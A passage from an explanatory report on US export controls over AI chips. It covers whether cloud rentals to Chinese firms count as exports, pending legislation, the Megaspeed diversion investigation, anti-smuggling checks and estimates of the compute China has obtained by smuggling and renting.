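A bare-metal tenant controls all the software on the server, and so has far more control than the customer in the 2009 letter, who ran a set program without needing to know anything about cloud computing. But controlling the software does not give the tenant physical possession of the server.

The answer could change if the tenant's own staff worked in the building, replaced parts and held the only keys to the server room. The tenant would then have something close to possession, and the host's claim to be the end user would be less convincing. That claim would be especially weak if the tenant could remove a server without the host's permission.

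#### A physical lease

Under a two-year lease, the Malaysian company delivers 50 servers to a building that the Beijing company's local subsidiary runs. The subsidiary now receives the servers as well as using them. It is a new end user, so the delivery is an in-country transfer to a Chinese-headquartered company, and the headquarters test requires a licence.

It does not matter that the Malaysian company still owns the servers, because neither definition mentions ownership. The 2009 opinion does not apply, because possession of a physical item has changed.

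#### A lease with an option to buy

The tenant's option to buy the servers changes little by itself while they stay in the host's racks under the host's control. If the tenant exercises the option and takes the servers away, that is a transfer. If the tenant buys them but leaves them in place, it has probably received them too, because it owns them and the host is now storing and powering them on its behalf.

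The price of a purchase option matters from the start. An option to buy the whole cluster for $1 after five years will almost certainly be exercised if the chips still work. A seller who had seen that contract would find it hard to deny "knowledge" that the chips would end up with a Chinese company. The seller would learn much less from an option to buy at the market price.

#### A subtenant

Here the Malaysian host rents the cluster to a Singaporean cloud company, which rents it to the company in Beijing. No item moves at either step, so on the older view this arrangement is as lawful as a direct rental.

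The difference is that the host sees a Singaporean customer, and the 2009 opinion did not require it to ask about nationality. If the subtenant were designing missiles, the weapons restrictions would apply to a US host only if the host knew, which is harder to prove with a cloud company in between. But the host could not safely ignore obvious warning signs, since BIS cautioned in May 2025 that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. The November 2026 rule addresses this case by covering indirect as well as direct access.

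### The argument that renting defeats the controls

Many people in Washington find these distinctions beside the point. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, told the House in January 2026 that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The chip controls aim to deny Chinese companies, and through them the Chinese military, the ability to train and run the most advanced AI models.
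2. A rented chip trains the same model as an owned one.
3. Therefore a Chinese company that can rent enough chips loses little by being unable to buy them, and the controls fail.

Hardly anyone disputes that a rented chip can train the same models as one the user possesses. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and physically possessing them, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*.

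Huang told the senators that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole in it. His claim has some support, because BIS had known about such rentals since at least October 2023 and left most of them alone. Tan also suspects that Congress and successive administrations may have had strategic reasons for leaving the cloud unregulated. But the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted some cloud access, so the Biden administration was not content with the policy by then. Huang also has an interest in the answer, as Nvidia's sales to data centers with Chinese tenants look much better if the government intended them.

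The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by listing "remote access workarounds" alongside chip smuggling as ways to "evade or outright violate" US controls. He called Chinese developers' use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unacceptable (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). His objection may be a good reason to change the law, but it does not make the earlier rentals a violation. Huang's prepared statement dealt with the smuggling allegations separately. He planned to tell senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

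The claim about the controls' purpose needs some qualification. Tan points out that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, still require physical access to chips, which renting does not provide. But renting is enough for training leading models and for intelligence analysis. BIS justified the controls partly on the grounds that trained models could help with weapons design and military planning, and the argument is strong on that point.

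#### What a host can do that a seller cannot

The main objection to treating rental as export is that the host keeps control of the chips. It can monitor what a tenant does, limit how many chips it uses, or cut it off, whereas the US government can't retrieve a chip that is already in China. If the government decided that Chinese AI had become too dangerous, it could try to end the rentals within weeks.

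According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, though they have the technical means to do so.

US intelligence agencies could do some of the monitoring, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Tan thinks this could help the government track Chinese developers' progress. It is unclear how much the government would learn. The benefit is greatest when the provider is American, because the law is much harder to apply to a Chinese company that rents from a Singaporean neocloud in Malaysia.

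Cutting off a tenant can stop it from training future models on the rented chips, but not from using a model it has already trained. The tenant can copy a finished model to China, where no host can delete it. If training takes seven weeks, a government that noticed the rental in the eighth would be too late to stop that model but could still slow down the next one. Developers keep training new models, and an owner of smuggled chips, unlike a tenant who has been cut off, can go on doing so for as long as the chips work.

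#### Keeping customers on American chips

Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on US technology. Their engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and the rent they pay helps fund more of those chips. If the United States cuts off their access, these customers may turn to Huawei sooner. Data centers in Southeast Asia might also switch to avoid checking every customer, although Tan notes that Chinese suppliers currently have few AI chips to spare for export.

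Supporters of controls reply that rentals help Chinese developers catch up with American ones and compete with them for customers. Another problem with Nvidia's argument is that the Chinese government already pushes its technology companies to buy domestic chips, so tenants such as Alibaba and ByteDance can rent American chips abroad while supporting an alternative at home.

Other objections accept that renting a chip is much like owning one but question whether restricting rentals is wise. Tan describes cloud controls as leverage that the United States can use only once, and warns that China might retaliate. In 2025 China restricted rare earth exports in response to US tariffs and a wider set of US export controls. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs. But leaving the cloud open also reduces US bargaining power somewhat, because a threat to withhold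 chip licences has less force while Chinese companies can rent the same chips elsewhere.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has twice come close to settling the legal question. The House passed the first Remote Access Security Act by voice vote on 9 September 2024. The Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee the next day, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, and it did not advance further.

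Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version of the bill in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the statute from which BIS gets most of its powers. That statute covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the bill would add remote access throughout. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access in three parts:

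- A foreign person gains access to an item under US jurisdiction.
- The person does so through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Commerce Secretary has determined that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

The bill would not ban any rental by itself. BIS would first have to write regulations, keeping two congressional committees informed but not needing their approval. Anyone who then broke the regulations would face the same kinds of penalties as for an illegal export. Even negligent access would meet the definition, but prosecutors would still have to prove the usual state of mind for a crime.

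The definition that the House passed is broader than some of its supporters suggested. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it covered foreign persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but it refers to any "foreign person" and does not name a country. It is also not limited to chips, and Baker McKenzie notes that it could apply to software that customers use online. The Commerce Secretary's determination, rather than the definition, would keep an ordinary German customer of an online accounting program outside the controls.

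The bill is with the Senate Banking Committee, which also questioned Huang, and The Lobby lists no Senate vote. Baker McKenzie thought the bill was not important enough politically to get floor time through the normal process but might pass by unanimous consent, which is quick but can be blocked by any one senator. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

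### Whether BIS could act without the bill

BIS acted on remote access in November without waiting for the Senate to act on the bill. That seems hard to reconcile with what the bill's supporters told the House in January. Lawler said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access", and Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said that the bill would give BIS the statutory authority to control it. If BIS still needed that authority in January, its legal basis for acting in November is open to question.

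BIS can regulate the chip without regulating the rental. Selling a chip to a data center in Malaysia is still an export or reexport, and BIS can require a licence for the sale because of how the data center plans to use the chip, just as it does for weapons uses. Six months before the rule, Tan noted that BIS could include conditions on remote use in chip licences but had rarely chosen to. The old APP exception and the January 2026 H200 policy both contained such a condition.

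BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds a licence requirement for exports, reexports and in-country transfers made with knowledge that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other listed places. BIS's legal position on new shipments seems strong.

BIS has a weaker case when the chips are already in place. When a Malaysian data center replaces an Australian tenant with a Chinese one, no chip moves and nobody new receives one. BIS treats the switch as an in-country transfer, which makes sense only if the end use has changed. The data center could cite the 2009 opinion and reply that it uses the chips as before. BIS could answer that it now requires a licence for this particular use, and that it can change its regulations despite an advisory opinion.

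BIS threatened data centers that already had Chinese tenants with "future export restrictions" if they kept renting to them without a licence. That is milder than calling each further day of the rental a violation, and it may mean BIS was less sure of its power over existing contracts.

A court may never decide whether renting a chip counts as exporting it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's actions under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company could still argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute, perhaps as a defence in an enforcement case. But the companies with the most at stake need BIS to approve their chip shipments, so they may not want to sue it.

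BIS has much less power over data centers inside the United States. A sale from Nvidia to an American cloud company in Virginia is not an export, so BIS has no licence to attach a condition to. Rogelberg reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from US data centers, which the November rule does not cover. The bill would add most to BIS's powers over these data centers. Tan expected that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead.

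Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the rule "materially narrows" the old position but does not entirely overturn it. A small rental to a Chinese company, or a rental on American soil, is still a service and needs no licence unless another restriction applies.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also used the November rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that gave remote access to Chinese-headquartered companies. The firm suggests that affected companies consider objecting during the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

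One sentence in the rule's introduction leaves room for such a dispute. BIS wrote that a licence is already required to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China and the other listed places. This may only restate the headquarters test. It could also mean that when a neocloud bought chips because a Chinese tenant had already signed a rental contract, as happened with many of the largest rentals, the chips were "for" that tenant and the seller needed a licence all along.

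Much of the evidence is against the broad reading. BIS had said since 2009 that computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. In May 2025 it warned about training for Chinese companies only where there was a link to weapons or military intelligence. In the November document, it described the controls on data centers as "new restrictions". The bill's sponsors thought the law did not cover remote access, and Tan, writing in May 2026, called these rentals "perfectly legal". BIS's best argument is probably that the 2009 letter described a shared pool of machines, and that a cluster bought for one Chinese company is different. That argument might work against an extreme case, such as a lease with a $1 option to buy, but it is a poor basis for condemning ordinary rentals in hindsight.

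Confusion over direct sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had led to a similar disagreement. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules. BIS could at least cite the headquarters test in that case, but it has no equivalent text for customers who rent chips.

The answer matters beyond the original buyer and seller because the EAR prohibits anyone from going ahead with a transaction when they know a violation has occurred. If a cluster's chips reached Malaysia illegally, a company that repairs them, buys them second-hand or refinances the loan could be taking a legal risk. Criminal charges over an openly documented rental would be difficult, because a defendant accused of acting wilfully could produce BIS's own letters. Civil penalties are the more realistic threat because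 they do not require proof of wilfulness.

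## Telling a real data center from a front company

A neocloud that plans to rent out chips in Malaysia has a lawful reason to buy thousands of them at once. A company that plans to smuggle some of them into China can give the same reason, and the seller cannot easily tell the two apart. Before November 2026, even having a Chinese tenant was little evidence that a company was smuggling chips.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, modelled chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which describes two likely routes for large-scale diversion. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy in bulk from manufacturers and re-export a portion.

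If a cloud company diverts 300 of its 1,000 servers, it still has 700 to show visitors, along with real customers and a large electricity bill. An inspector who checks only that the data center exists will miss the diversion. A front company can therefore be anything from a business that exists only on paper to a working data center that also sells some of its servers.

### What the seller knew

The headquarters test applies only if the seller has "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. A seller who checked properly and still believed a convincing lie does not have knowledge in this sense. But the definition also treats "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, so a careless seller may still meet it.

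BIS's general guidance on knowing one's customer, which is part of the regulations, explains what warning signs do:

1. If nothing about an order is suspicious, the seller can generally rely on what the buyer says.
2. A warning sign obliges the seller to ask questions.
3. If the answers explain the sign, the seller can go ahead.
4. If they don't, the seller should hold the shipment or take the case to BIS. If it ships anyway, BIS may conclude that it knew.

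Plenty of honest orders have a warning sign, so a sign doesn't prove diversion.

### The May 2025 warning signs

On 13 May 2025, BIS published a list of warning signs for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The main ones are:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The delivery address is unclear, or does not look like a place that would use such chips.
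- Payment comes from a company or country that the end-user paperwork does not mention.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A cloud provider cannot or will not confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS also advised sellers to check when a new customer was founded and who ultimately owns it.

The warning sign about Chinese users is odd because renting to them was largely lawful at the time. Any neocloud with an openly Chinese tenant would have triggered it. The seller would then have had to confirm that the tenant was only renting, which is hard to do remotely.

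An invented company, Orchid Bay Compute, illustrates how the list works. In mid-2025 it orders 500 eight-chip H200 servers for about $150 million and says it will rent them out from a data center in Malaysia.

| What the seller finds | A possible innocent explanation | How the seller could check |
|---|---|---|
| The company is a year old and has never bought AI chips | Many neoclouds are this young | Ask for customer contracts and speak to the engineers |
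| Its registered office is a shared suite with no staff | The machines are elsewhere, and a small cloud company needs few people | Visit the data center |
| A Hong Kong trading firm pays the deposit | An investor or customer is lending the money | Read the loan agreement and find out who owns the payer |
| The landlord has reserved 2 megawatts for the servers | More power will arrive later | Ask the landlord for dates and deliver in stages |
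| The company declines installation and support | It has its own technicians | Ask who they are and whether the machines come online |

The last row comes from BIS's older general list. The power shortage is the hardest warning sign to explain away. An eight-chip server of this kind can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2 megawatts can run about 200 of them, not counting the power needed for cooling. A careful seller would deliver 200 and hold the other 300 until the site has enough power for them.

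Some signs of a front company are much more informative than others, and a sign that most honest young companies share is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 5% of new neocloud buyers divert chips. If 90% of the diverters and 70% of the honest buyers have no earlier purchases, finding that a buyer has none raises the chance of diversion only from 5% to about 6%. If half of the diverters but only 5% of the honest buyers use an unexplained third-party payer, finding one raises the chance from 5% to about 34%.

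Payment by someone other than the stated end user is a warning sign that has appeared in a prosecution. In August 2025, US prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals over exports by their company, ALX Solutions. According to a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the goods went through Singapore and Malaysia in at least 21 shipments, and companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, rather than the stated end users, allegedly paid for them.

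A seller who asks too many questions may lose a $150 million order to a competitor. CNAS also notes that AI chip companies mostly lack defence companies' long experience with sensitive exports.

### Megaspeed's origins and purchases

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the newest Super Micro indictment, is the most important test of these warning signs. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. No court has found that it did, and the company denies wrongdoing.

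Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, a spinoff of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), it took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, who was a director and managing director of Megaspeed from March to November 2023. That November, Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, became the sole owner. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only registered director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

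Megaspeed's change of name, owner and business in 2023 was a better clue for sellers than its date of incorporation, which was seven years before the chip controls. The company won Nvidia's partner status within four days of its creation as a neocloud, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today. It later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

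Reports give very different figures for Megaspeed's purchases because they count different things. According to Liang, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Rogelberg reports that Megaspeed is suspected of funnelling chips worth at least $7.5 billion, but nobody has published an inventory that would confirm this.

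In December 2026, Reuters reported a still larger total of $13.3 billion, based on internal company records. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that the figure covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025. One cluster could appear in the total several times, for example as a purchase contract, a customer's deposit and a loan. The total also includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. It is therefore a poor measure of how many chips the company received.

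The same records show that leasing and hardware buying can overlap closely. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, made $3.6 billion in deposits. The Straits Times describes billions of dollars of these deposits as refundable and reports agreements with Apex for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028.

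This could be an ordinary but very large rental in which the tenant helped pay for the machines, or it could be a purchase presented as a rental, which would have required a licence under the headquarters test. The size of a deposit does not show which it was.

Stanciuc also reports an $804 million order for newer Blackwell machines from a supplier linked to Inspur, the Chinese technology company on the Entity List. In an earlier letter summarising a New York Times investigation, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) describes chips reaching Megaspeed through an Inspur subsidiary. A link to Inspur gives the seller reason to ask questions, but it does not establish that the chips went to Inspur.

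### What investigators have found

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In a public update on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

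The two departments did not say what the agents found. According to Cotton's letter, US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center, and the company's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty. The company might have been storing the chips until it had power or racks for them, as often happens in new data centers, or it might equally have been planning to ship them elsewhere. An inspector would need to return and check whether chips with the same serial numbers were running.

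In October 2025 Nvidia told reporters that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and that the chips were where they were supposed to be. It had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, but that may have been a precaution. Nvidia had sold the chips, so it had an interest in finding them in place, and visits to several sites do not account for every chip.

Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Ng (2026), in *What is Megaspeed*, says the investigation concerns suspected false declarations over server purchases, a theory similar to the one in Singapore's fraud case. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the investigation was continuing. He also said officers had earlier investigated Alice Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*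 (2026).

Megaspeed has replied that it cooperated with the US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that on 12 November the company said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance. A complete count could help the company a great deal, but to be convincing it would have to start from the manufacturers' sales records, because a list of the chips Megaspeed still holds would not include any it no longer has.

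A more specific allegation came on 28 November, when Bloomberg reported, in the article that Free Malaysia Today carried, that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. If so, someone probably broke US export law, because BIS had not allowed sales of these chips to China. Huang's link to the building is weaker evidence of Megaspeed's involvement than a serial number showing that the company once owned the chips.

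The superseding indictment of 8 December is the first formal accusation of diversion to mention Megaspeed, though the company is not a defendant.

### The blacklisting of November 2026

BIS announced on 23 November that it was adding Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four subsidiaries and Alibaba's Apex to the Entity List. It will review any application to supply them with items subject to the EAR under a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. It doesn't have to prove diversion to list a company, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state that any had occurred.

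Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the Megaspeed listing would stop chip sales. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that listings aimed at AI chips often carry a footnote extending them to foreign-made products containing US technology, but that BIS omitted it from this one. BIS replied that its other rules already cover AI chips made abroad. BIS is probably right, since the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips now applies to shipments to any country.

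Megaspeed was added to the Entity List seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. Until then, a distributor who searched the list would not have found the company, although the New York Times investigation and Cotton's letter had been public since October 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that he had been careful not to upset China.

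The listing had commercial effects within days. DayOne, the data center operator that also supplies ByteDance, cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). But the listing does not require Megaspeed to give up the chips it has.

Nvidia's own checks also raise a possible conflict of interest. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 over personal relationships, including one with Alice Huang. The board reinstated him on 23 November under pressure from Trump, and he testified to the Senate as chief executive ten days later. A chief executive with a personal tie to someone at a customer should stay out of decisions about approving, supplying chips to or investigating that customer. The four-day approval in 2023 looks hasty, but it does not show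 that he took part in it or that the relationship had begun by then. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia responded to the Reuters records by saying its "policy is to comply".

### Site visits and serial numbers

In an end-use check, an officer visits the stated user and compares what is there with what the exporter declared. BIS has few people to do this. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, though that number may have risen since, and it completed about 1,500 checks worldwide for all controlled products. CNAS reported in 2025 that the White House wanted to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. CNAS also estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual spending on export enforcement.

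Officers also need the host government's cooperation, which Singapore gave in the Megaspeed check. Checks in China are much harder. According to a congressional letter about chipmaking equipment, cited by the House committee, visits need advance permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort.

A visit can establish that a data center exists, has power, and is running machines that day, but not what will happen the following week. Officers also should not rely on labels, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case showed. A better check is to switch on a machine, electronically read the serial numbers from its chips, and compare them with the manufacturer's records.

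The officer does not need to test every server. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and the officer picks *n* places at random from the full purchase list, the chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of the servers are missing, an officer who checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 2% are missing, the chance falls to about 45%, and the officer needs to check about 150 to reach 95%. These odds hold only if the officer, not the company, chooses which servers to check, works from the seller's list and arrives with little warning.

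Another weakness of serial numbers is that servers can move legally. An owner may sell old machines or send broken ones for repair. CNAS proposed that BIS require a notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. An inspector could then tell a recorded sale from an unexplained absence.

Employees may know more about a site than an inspector can learn in a day. CNAS recommended paying whistleblowers, modelled on a US securities programme that gives them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. For a diversion worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that could exceed a warehouse worker's lifetime earnings. Rewards could also attract false reports from rivals and former staff, so investigators would still have to check each tip.

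### Owners and customers

Ownership records are easy to search and can reveal a Chinese parent company before any chips ship. But a company register lists legal owners and directors, who may not be the people running the company. Alice Huang's registered directorship at Megaspeed ended in November 2023. US officials still described her as chief executive when they interviewed her in June 2025, and the company says she left on 30 August that year.

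Whether the sales were legal could depend on who runs the company. According to Cotton's letter, most of Megaspeed's executives were based in China. If its real headquarters were also there, and the sellers knew it, the headquarters test would have applied to its purchases from November 2023 on.

Even with a correct ownership record, a seller may not know whether a listing applies. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports, from Megaspeed's 2024 accounts, that the company had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. BIS named only four. In September 2025, BIS had adopted a rule that would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) then suspended it until 9 November 2026. If the rule is back in force,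 it also covers any remaining Megaspeed subsidiaries at least half owned by the listed companies.

Operators can check their own customers. A neocloud can ask a tenant to name its ultimate parent, find out who pays its bills, require it to disclose subtenants, and see where users log in from. For years many operators had little legal reason to do this, but the November 2026 rule has changed that for some.

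These checks work best against a tenant who hides behind a subsidiary whose owner is publicly known, such as ByteDance's Spring in Singapore. They work less well when a genuine local company rents the chips and passes them on. A login that appears to come from Singapore may come from an engineer in Beijing who connects through a Singaporean server. And if the neocloud is itself the front, it has no reason to report honestly on its customers.

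A colocation landlord is better placed in that case because it does not own the chips but can measure the electricity they use. If 300 of a tenant's 1,000 servers disappeared, the maximum load would fall by about 30%. The landlord could notice this drop without looking at anyone's data, but would still have to rule out ordinary causes, such as idle servers or repairs.

Privacy is a stronger objection when an operator looks at the work itself. A hospital or bank may not accept a host that can read its programs, and bare-metal tenants often rent whole machines to prevent that. Billing records, ownership and total power use reveal much less, and they are usually enough to decide whom to investigate further.

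### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location by answering a message from a computer at a known place. The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in the chip.
2. A trusted computer, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
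4. The landmark verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. They have to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most about 100 kilometres. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres. It could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

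A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little, because congestion, indirect cables and security equipment all add delay. A chip that has never left Johor might occasionally reply so slowly that China can't be ruled out. Landmarks also have to be close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply from a chip there would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond to rule out China.

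The method depends on the key staying inside the right chip. Anyone who extracted it could respond from another machine, and faulty software could have a similar effect. A chip that doesn't respond might be in Shenzhen, but it might also be broken, switched off or on a network that blocks outside messages. Inspectors would have to follow up on the chips that don't respond, but they would know where to go first.

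Location checks also don't detect leasing. A chip in Johor that ByteDance rents would pass, because it is where its owner declared it to be.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Operators can choose to install it, mainly to monitor their machines' health, and Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips. Honest operators could use it to reassure a supplier or a bank, but a smuggler can leave it off. CNAS suggested that export licences require owners abroad to show periodically that their chips are not in China. An owner who could not do so would attract attention.

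Some customers worry about what else such software might do. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, while US lawmakers were calling for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued against adding any way to disable them remotely. A delay check does not need to read a customer's data or be able to switch off a chip. But foreign customers would have to trust that an American company had built only the delay check, and any extra remote connection gives attackers another target.

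### The Chip Security Act

Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House version followed. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Under this wording, a chip already installed in Malaysia would not need a mechanism unless it moved or changed hands.

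Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible mechanisms under the bill, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. The bill therefore does not necessarily require chips to report their location, though it is often described as a tracking law. An attestation is only a company's statement about where its chips are, and a front company would presumably be willing to sign one.

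The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions, though not in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not comment. The company's optional software makes Foster's account plausible, but a tool for willing customers on the newest chips is easier to build than one that must work reliably on every controlled chip and resist tampering by the chip's owner.

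Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text refers to "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. A company that knew the date of an inspection could prepare. Rehman also objects that a year is too long to wait, although the Commerce Department could act sooner.

By 8 December 2026, the House had added the bill and two other export-control bills to its annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package, but Bloomberg expected it to do so within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If the one-year limit survives in the final text and the president signs the package in December, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

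## How much computing power each channel supplies

Smuggling and renting have probably given Chinese companies similar amounts of AI computing power. The central estimates are about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 and about 670,000 rented as of May 2026. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so it is unclear which channel is larger.

H100-equivalents measure a mixed stock of chips by the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual method, which is to divide each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half.

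### Why nobody can count the chips directly

Smugglers hide their shipments, and landlords have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their tenants. If cloud companies track how much they rent to Chinese customers, they do not publish it or, as far as the researcher Cassia King knows, tell the US government. Researchers therefore work from indirect evidence, and each kind has its own bias:

- Indictments and press investigations give quantities for particular smuggling schemes, but only for those that somebody discovered.
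- Trade records show the value of servers moving between countries, but usually not which chips are inside.
- Manufacturers' sales data limit how many chips can be available to rent, but do not identify the tenants.
- News of rental contracts gives the size of individual clusters, though often the planned size and not what the operator installed.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It started with a database of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out shipments known to have failed. The database covers about 157,000 chips allegedly diverted or unaccounted for, with the combined computing power of about 282,000 H100s.

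Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Super Micro case and 111,000 for Megaspeed, and both numbers are open to dispute.

In the Super Micro case, Epoch AI counts all $2.5 billion of servers that the unnamed Southeast Asian company bought, although prosecutors have specified only $510 million worth that went to China. The higher figure has a basis in the indictment, which also alleges that the company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most went to China.

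The Megaspeed figure comes from an audit in late 2025, when Nvidia looked for the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had imported and found about 86,000 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Epoch AI recorded the other 50,000 as missing. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. But Grunewald also reports that Nvidia said it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers.

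Counting only the $510 million of Super Micro servers and leaving out Megaspeed would reduce the documented total from 282,000 to about 60,000.

#### From known cases to a total

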